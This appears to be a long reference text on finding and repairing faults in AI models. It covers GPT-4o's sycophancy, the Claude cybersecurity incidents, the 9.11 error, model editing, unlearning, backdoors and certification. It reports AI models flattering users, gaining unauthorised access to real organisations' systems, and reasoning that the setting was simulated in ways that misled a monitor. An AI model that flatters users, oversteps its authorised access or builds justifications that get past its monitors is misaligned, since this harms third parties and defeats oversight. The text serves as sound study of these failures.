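A year earlier, OpenAI had explained a more serious failure with weaker evidence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

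*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage.

That second report, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

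A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − w)·main + w·thumbs

where w is the weight on user feedback. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| w | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each shift the weight by 0.2, training still favours the frank answer when either change is tested alone, but begins to favour flattery when both are made together.

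OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". Going back to the old version fixed the problem, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused it but doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The report doesn't describe retraining the model with one change left out or examining the network.

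OpenAI was more definite about why the fault reached users. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests and said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, neither of which requires knowing what inside the model caused the fault.

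### What Claude models took to be real

In the next case, the developer misinterpreted a model's reasons. In four incidents, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The test instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products.

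Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported the first three incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures. At the time, the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation, as they had regularly written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

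Most of the new evidence came from experiments on the transcripts. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached the same conclusion only three times, for about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence when it had not already committed to a plan.

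The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, they added signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step in about 45% of cases either way. If the model had acted mainly because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed this rate. A flat statement that the system was on the public internet did stop the original plan completely, although in 22% of the continuations the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

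Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this by adding different pieces of information to the transcript:

| Added information | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business that had existed for years | 67% |
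| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A more forceful note from the operator | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while evidence that the target was real made little. Training a model to recognise real systems would not have helped Opus 4.7, which had already identified the target as real.

Reminders became less effective as Mythos 5 continued working. When the investigators reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful action, it stopped in 90% of cases, but it stopped in only 40% when three turns of its own work came between the reminder and the action. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum contributed to the biased reasoning.

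All these experiments change only the model's inputs, so they identify what the behaviour depended on but not what inside the network produced it. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and a tool that measures how much an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions of its activations indicated that the surroundings were real. Activations associated with words such as "probably" were also somewhat more common in sentences about a simulation, at 11.6% of positions compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

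Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model had doubts it didn't express. Some descriptions that appear to reveal an excuse, such as "building a justification for continuing", may only summarise what the model was writing. The 19% would also be more informative next to the rate for a model whose surroundings really are simulated, since these descriptions might often mention reality whenever the subject comes up. Anthropic trusts reading the model's reasoning and questioning it more than its other two methods, editing transcripts and inspecting activations, because researchers have more experience with the first two. This is a little surprising, since the July diagnosis had gone wrong because it relied on the model's written reasoning.

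One of Anthropic's automatic monitors made the same mistake. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Mild forms of biased reasoning occurred in roughly 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the rewards were not directly encouraging them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. It was right about this, and Anthropic thinks so much training in simulated settings may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

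Anthropic ran the kind of experiment missing from both OpenAI cases, and it provides the best evidence about training. Before release, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one without certain exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. It later resumed training from a midpoint with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the median score was 6 at the midpoint, 4 in the released model and 2 in the new version. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The experiment shows that the exercises reduce the behaviour, but it doesn't explain where the behaviour came from, since it was already present at the midpoint.

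By the time of this assessment, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had announced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and stricter rules for outside testing partners. These measures would work whatever the model's reasons were.

### Why 9.11 looked larger than 9.8

Neurons are central to only the smallest of these failures. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues released machine-written descriptions of every neuron in this model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Their research laboratory, Transluce, used the descriptions in Monitor, an interface that shows the neurons behind an answer and lets the user switch them off. For this error, Monitor showed neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11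 comes after 9:8. The model could answer correctly when such neurons were switched off.

The ablation supports part of this explanation, because the neurons evidently contributed to the error. But their labels came from text that activates them, and a neuron that responds to Bible verses may respond to section numbers more generally. The ablation can't show which label is correct, because switching the neuron off would have the same effect either way.

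Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same error in the same model and located the cause elsewhere. The model answered incorrectly when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, but correctly when the layout was simpler. Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a correct run into an incorrect one, and the model then answered correctly. Copying in the opposite direction created the error. The same method failed in layers 9 and 11, and copying whole layers produced gibberish.

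Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. However, these runs used a setting in which the model always picks its most likely next word, so they amount to one result repeated 1,000 times. A better test is whether the finding holds for other numbers:

| Numbers compared | Answer in the question-and-answer layout | Answer after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Correct |
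| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Still wrong |

Sandoval reports success on 80% of the pairs, but the error occurred in only two of the five pairs, and the intervention fixed one of those two. The claim that any eight even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while no set of odd-numbered heads works, also needs replication. Heads are numbered largely arbitrarily, and there is no obvious reason why training would make odd and even ones behave differently.

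Sandoval also tried to correct the error by steering eight neurons, and failed. This doesn't refute Transluce's finding, because Sandoval chose the neurons for being more active in the failing layout, not for any connection with dates or verses. Most of the eight had nearly the same activation whether the model was right or wrong.

The table is also a problem for simpler explanations. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes errors of this type to the way models split text into tokens. If 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", a model that compares only the last tokens will find 11 larger than 9 or 8. But this explanation predicts a wrong answer for all five pairs in every layout. The idea that the model reads the numbers as Bible verses or dates has a similar problem, because 8.12 would then come after 8.7, and the model ranked those two correctly.

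Other research suggests that such models handle numbers digit by digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested a related model, Llama 3 8B, on pairs of whole numbers that differ in one digit. The model chose the larger number 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens did and 92% when the hundreds did. If it compared the numbers by overall size, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

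A model may also have the right answer available and fail to give it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), models were only 50–70% accurate when asked to compare numbers written in different notations, but probes could read the comparison from their activations more reliably. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces a number comparison to 12 neurons in two neighbouring layers. Some of these neurons compare numbers within a limited range, while others identify the range. An explanation of the 9.11 error could build on this kind of mechanism, although the study doesn't explain that error.

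After two years, researchers have several mechanisms that partly explain a model's mistake about two numbers. Anyone can download the model, but Meta has not released its training data, so researchers can't easily look for the cause in training.

### What the published cases can't show

None of the four cases has both an established training cause and an established mechanistic cause. OpenAI found a training cause for the goblins and a probable one for the flattery, but no mechanistic cause for either. Researchers have proposed mechanisms for the 9.11 error but have not identified a training cause. Anthropic has incomplete evidence of both kinds of cause for the Claude incidents.

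Knowing the training cause was enough for OpenAI to change the rewards and data, but it helped less in predicting where else a habit would appear. OpenAI learned about the raccoons and pigeons by searching the data, and GPT-5.5 had the goblin habit before OpenAI could apply the fix to it. Knowing the mechanism might not have allowed a quicker repair, because finding a component doesn't guarantee that changing it will help.

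Four cases are also far too few to estimate how often developers find a cause, and companies choose which cases to publish. Suppose companies explain 20% of the strange behaviours they investigate, and publish half of the explained cases but only 5% of the unexplained ones. From every 100 investigations, readers would see ten explained cases and four unexplained ones, and might conclude that developers succeed 71% of the time.

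Publicity also affects which failures companies explain publicly. Engadget suggests that OpenAI published its account of the goblins because so many people were talking about them. The sycophantic update was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, and Anthropic's first report came nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The goblins were also easy to investigate because uses of a word can be counted. A slight tendency to give certain users worse advice might never attract enough attention to be investigated. And when a company's report mentions no work on the model's internals, the company may still have done such work but found nothing it wanted to publish.

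Outsiders can repeat the 9.11 experiments, but they can't rescore OpenAI's training answers or retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up reward. Anthropic has allowed more outside checking than OpenAI. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

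## Attempts to repair a fault inside the network

A developer who knows which part of a network produces a fault might try to correct that part directly, without collecting new data or retraining. This assumes that a fault should be fixed where it occurs, which may not be true even in a tiny network.

Take the counting network with the planted fault described earlier. Its output is h1 − h2 instead of h1 − 2·h2, so it wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are on. The obvious repair is to restore the −2. But one can also leave the faulty weight alone and double every number in h2:

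h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2)

This doubles h2 on every input and makes the output correct again, even though the repair is in a different place from the fault.

### Rewriting a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method for changing one fact in a language model, for example to make it place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They first located the fact with a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model probably gets the answer wrong. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the clean run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

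Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

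ROME treats the output weights W of one such layer as a memory. The neuron activations that a subject produces are a key k, and the layer returns the value W·k. To edit a fact, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model say "Paris", then changes W so that the layer returns v for that key:

W′ = W + (v − W·k)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is estimated from Wikipedia text and records which activations tend to occur together. For the key k itself, the formula gives exactly v. For any other key q, the layer's output moves by

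(v − W·k) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If the fraction is 0.2 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark gets a fifth of the push towards Paris. C keeps the fraction small for typical keys, but the fraction can't be zero for every other subject because there are far more subjects than neurons in the layer.

After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of test questions. Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

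### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference one fact at a time. The study traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters in which ROME normally edits layer 6. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best on facts that tracing places at that layer. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits still succeeded.

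They also measured how well an edit's success could be predicted. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. This is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left hardly any variation for tracing to explain.

Their other experiments don't have this problem. They tested simple finetuning and MEMIT as well as ROME, and tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

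Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong enough change at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others, because all layers write to the same residual stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. Tracing did help with the choice of token, since ROME works better on average when it edits at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens, but it didn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

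Hase and colleagues studied short factual sentences in fairly small models, and a method that locates individual neurons might do better than one that locates layers. Even so, their result weakens the common argument that a successful repair shows the investigator found the cause, since an edit might work almost anywhere. This may be why some researchers could correct the 9.11 error by changing neurons and others by changing attention heads.

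### Edits in realistic use

The near-perfect scores for editing came from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their answers to questions they had got wrong, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and then let them answer normally. Six methods that score about 96% in the usual tests succeeded only 38.5% of the time in Llama-2-7b-chat.

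The usual tests of an edited model feed it the correct answer as it goes along. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Carlos". The test counts an error, replaces "Carlos" with "Horacio", and has the model predict the next word. If the model then produces "Coppola", it gets half the marks for an answer it would not have given on its own. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they don't detect any nonsense that follows.

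Success rates varied widely around the average. In the same model, ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time, while a method called GRACE succeeded 1.2% of the time. Finetuning a limited part of the model, without trying to trace the fact, succeeded 61.1% of the time. In a newer model, Llama-3-8b, ROME did better than this finetuning, with 69.1% against 56.0%.

An edit can also make a model produce the right words without encoding the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed such negated questions on all four datasets. When they made the edit with the negated sentence instead,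 the model still completed both versions with "English". The edits seem to link a name to a word, largely regardless of the words in between. The methods also did much worse on questions about whether the new fact was true or false.

Developers would need to make many edits, and the unwanted changes add up. If each edit moves an unrelated key's output by 2% of the full change, in a random direction, the total shift after 1,000 edits would typically be about 0.02 × √1000, or 63% of the full change. Yang and colleagues found that average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

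Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, looked for damage that the usual checks miss. After 1,000 edits, the models answered questions about unedited facts, with three documents to consult: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The unedited model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 59.2% right. This fell to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and to 47.1% after gentle finetuning with LoRA, the method described earlier that adds two thin matrices. The LoRA model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not change, although the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Random changes of the same size as the LoRA edits caused almost none of the confusion about evidence.

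MEMIT had changed five layers, and Anand also tried to find which one was responsible for the damage. Applying the changes to any one layer had almost no effect, and undoing them in any one layer removed only about half the damage. An engineer who only applied the changes one layer at a time might have concluded that all five were harmless.

In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, the edited model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. The edits still had a success rate of 100%, and answers to neighbouring questions looked normal. One of the three combinations used an aggressive form of LoRA, so the damage was not specific to methods based on tracing.

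Newer editing methods score better on the standard measures. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their edits on one dataset in two Llama models, while its own method kept at least 95.5% in sequences of up to 1,301 edits. Those measures cover the new answer, rewordings of the question, and unrelated questions, and Anand's results show that a lot can go wrong even when the scores are good. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that process images and reason before answering. It found that methods which change the weights enough for an edit to generalise can destroy the format in which the model writes its reasoning.

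### Missed emergencies

Correcting facts is a narrow test of repair, because engineers more often want to correct a judgement. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for action, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, identified 65 of the hazards. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can adjust, identified 51.

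A linear probe on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 98.2%. This is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case, so guessing would give 50%. Basu and colleagues concluded that the activations contained much more information about hazards than the model's answers reflected, and tried four ways of using that information to improve the answers.

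In Steerling, they fixed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also steered Qwen by adding a multiple of the difference between its average activations on the hazards it caught and on those it missed. They did this at layer 22, where the two groups differed most in how highly the model ranked words such as "ambulance", and separately at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate. The table gives the best result for each approach, plus a second Steerling setting with its random control.

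| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to the 95th percentile of their values in caught hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised in an SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
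| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

(The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written half of the cases.)

The last intervention would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80, leaving 64 missed. Some of its effect is probably real, because at strength 5 the chosen direction had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction corrected 3 and disrupted 9. At strength 1, the chosen direction did no better than a random one. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could run this control at strength 10.

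However, the gap between what the model knows and what it does is smaller than it appears. Physicians wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients and their care teams. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician-written half, along with only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that knew nothing except which half a case came from would catch a hazard and a benign case in the right order, counting ties as half, with probability

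0.917 × 0.734 + ½ × (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.83

A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 83% without any medical knowledge, just by telling written exercises from real messages. The actual probe did better, but it already reached 96.4% at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of what it used may have been in the wording of the cases. Testing the probe separately within each half of the cases, and on a copy of the model with random weights, would show how much the model contributed.

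Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe and Qwen's answers. They calculated it by subtracting the share of hazards that Qwen caught, 45%, from the probe's AUROC, which is a different kind of measurement. On the same measure, accuracy across all cases, the probe scored 96% and Qwen's answers about 70%.

The scoring also understated how many hazards the model caught. A program searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised Qwen's count from 65 hazards to 105, and this gain of 40 was more than twice as many as the best intervention recovered. Basu and colleagues also used the original list to decide which cases counted as caught when they calculated the steering direction, so that direction may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.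 They argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but even if it does, the direction could still partly represent phrasing.

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. This SAE learned 16,384 features from only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature, and all the activations came from the same 400 cases. About 1,455 features were active on an average token, compared with 235 out of 30 million in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Raising random features also changed nothing. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change, but the result would have been the same if the intervention had been too weak or a programming error had stopped it from taking effect.

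The trial still supports the narrower conclusion that a direction may separate two groups of cases well without being much use for moving a case from one group to the other. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases and send them to a person. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that simple probes were very good at detecting harmful requests.

### Removing what a model knows

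Sometimes the fault is that a model has knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Unlearning methods train the model to lose that knowledge, and developers usually judge them by whether its scores fall on a test of the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had gone through unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some of the models seem to have learned something like a backdoor, in which the subject triggers a disruption of the answer.

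According to 新智元, a low score can mislead because a model may do no better than chance when the test asks for a letter from A to D, yet still give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. 新智元 also cites a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in which further training brought back much of the knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. Hiding knowledge can be worthwhile, since it stops casual misuse. But a developer who releases the weights needs to know whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden, because outsiders can retrain the model.

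Even ordinary facts are hard to remove cleanly. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and 新智元 reports that removing 15 of them required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they removed the knowledge that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American author, Jorge Luis Borges. The remaining neurons evidently still narrowed down the answer. Removing a false belief this way could leave the model with another that sounds just as plausible.

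Internal analysis can also improve unlearning. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks MLP weights down into interpretable features, identifies those for an unwanted concept, and removes them from the weights. Compared with leading methods, this approach was up to 31% better at leaving other knowledge intact and up to 38% more robust, but only slightly better at removing the concept. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) also make a lasting change, using SAE features. They note that most SAE methods work only while someone intervenes in the running model.

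Another way to limit side effects is to change only part of what a neuron does. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a neuron's activations for different concepts tend to fall into different ranges. If a neuron's activation is usually between 2 and 3 for one concept and between 5 and 6 for another, an engineer can target the second concept by suppressing the neuron only when its activation is between 5 and 6. They found that suppressing a neuron only within a range did much less damage to other concepts than switching it off entirely. This suggests that a neuron with several meanings can still be useful for repairs, as long as the activation ranges for those meanings are far enough apart.

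### Competing with a prompt

A repair inside the network needs to be compared with simpler remedies. AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of steering language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting and finetuning often did better on it than interpretability methods. Shone and Dunlap report that the output vectors of well-chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, with no training required. This doesn't show that they steer a model better than a good prompt.

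Prompting is a strong alternative to repairs inside the network because a prompt uses whatever mechanisms the model already has. A user who asks for shorter answers doesn't need to know which neurons control length or decide how strongly to intervene. A steering vector has to be set to the right strength, because one that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong makes the text incoherent.

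A prompt is less useful against a fault that appears only in unknown circumstances. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction that researchers had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions, and no single setting disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking some of them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't normally know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also reports that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers.

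Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose beyond interpretability research. They also ask how precisely the work specifies the action and how well it has been tested. By their checklist, a repair should beat prompting and finetuning, work in different settings, and leave other abilities intact.

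They see repairs to specific components as one of the most promising uses of interpretability, because retraining is expensive and can introduce new faults, but they concede that such repairs are "not yet fully practical". They list editing methods such as ROME among work already shown to be useful. That is hard to reconcile with the failures on negated questions and long series of edits, and it is not clear that ROME would pass their own checklist.

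Some of their other examples are more convincing. In robot learning, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed the result. They then discarded the harmful ones and got the best performance to date with 33% of the original data. Another group removed backdoors by training models while disturbing their internal representations. In both cases, the researchers used an analysis of the model to guide its training and did not have to edit the finished network by hand.

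Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors follows the same approach. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations when it displays the trait with those when it doesn't. Subtracting the vector from a finished model reduces the trait but can also make the model less capable. The researchers therefore added the vector while finetuning the model on data that encouraged the trait, and stopped adding it afterwards.

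It seems odd to prevent a trait by adding it, but a simple calculation shows why it can work. Suppose the training data rewards a total trait level of 1, made up of the model's own tendency a and the amount s that the researchers add:

a + s = 1

Without the vector, s is 0 and training pushes a up to 1. With s set to 1, a can stay at 0, and the trait disappears when the researchers remove the vector. Adding the vector during training limited the unwanted trait with less harm to general ability than subtracting it later. The researchers could also use persona vectors to identify, before training, the data likely to strengthen a trait. These experiments used small open models.

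There seems to be no published case from 2026 in which an analysis of a model's internals led to a repair that went into a released model. Orgad and colleagues' example involving Claude is a safety audit, in which Anthropic analysed activations to assess the model. OpenAI dealt with the goblins by changing rewards, data and a prompt, and simple retraining was enough to reverse emergent misalignment.

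Each of these remedies has a weakness. A prompt leaves the fault in the weights. Filtering the training data helps only models not yet trained on it, and it removes useful knowledge along with harmful knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that a developer may want to withhold knowledge of cybersecurity or viruses from most users but keep it for trusted ones. Retraining needs examples of the fault, and it may only suppress the behaviour.

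Still, retraining has a large advantage over editing by hand. The developer doesn't have to know where the fault is, because training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) found that finetuning had looked weak in earlier comparisons because it was badly implemented. A corrected version, limited to part of the network, clearly beat the leading editing methods and handled 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Its developers chose which part to train by trying different positions and comparing the results, an approach that Hase and colleagues' findings would support.

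Internal analysis may be most useful for identifying which examples to use in retraining. The auditor that found that the model would discuss Israeli food only in 2027 had to examine its neurons, because no ordinary prompt revealed the behaviour. Once developers know the trigger, they can write a few hundred prompts that contain it and train the model to answer them normally.

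## What testing, proof and safety standards can certify

A developer has to show that a model is safe enough to use, whether they have repaired a fault in it or never found one. In some industries, an authority must accept the evidence before the product can enter service. Aviation authorities have done this with software for decades, and their method depends on engineers being able to read the code.

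### How engineers certify ordinary software

DO-178C is the main guidance for software in civil aircraft. Engineers who follow it write down what the software must do, break that into more detailed requirements, and record which code implements each one. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, so that they notice any function nobody asked for.

They then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. This measurement is called structural coverage. Its purpose, as Pitchford explains for the toolmaker LDRA, is to demonstrate that the tests are effective and that no unintended or unverified code remains. The simplest version requires every statement to run at least once. A stricter one requires every yes-or-no decision to go both ways. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can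 change the result by itself. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the altitude is low and the landing gear is up:

| Altitude low | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

Changing only the altitude turns the warning off, and so does changing only the gear. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", two of these three tests would fail.

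In a neural network, every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test runs every statement. Engineers could instead treat each neuron as a decision and require tests that switch it on and off. The counting network from the beginning of this reference shows why this doesn't help much. Its output, h1 − 2·h2, should be 1 when exactly one input is on. Both neurons are off when both inputs are off, and on when both inputs are on, so two tests give full coverage. Suppose a faulty version computes h1 as ReLU(2·x2) instead of ReLU(x1 + x2). It correctly outputs 0 in both tests, but instead of 1 it outputs 0 when only x1 is on and 2 when only x2 is on.

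Test coverage is informative for ordinary programs because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason, and a test that reaches the branch can check whether it does what the programmer intended. Nobody wrote a network's weights to meet a requirement, and a language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks. An engineer can't list the weights that implement "refuse requests for malware", or show that the remaining weights do nothing unwanted.

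### How much testing can show

Testing doesn't require any knowledge of the code. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

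p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is less than one in a billion hours. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to a similar conclusion about conventional software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, and calculated that it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

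They also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on only 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Separate teams can write three versions of a program and use the majority output, but the versions may not fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in a million runs, at least two would fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability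 anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

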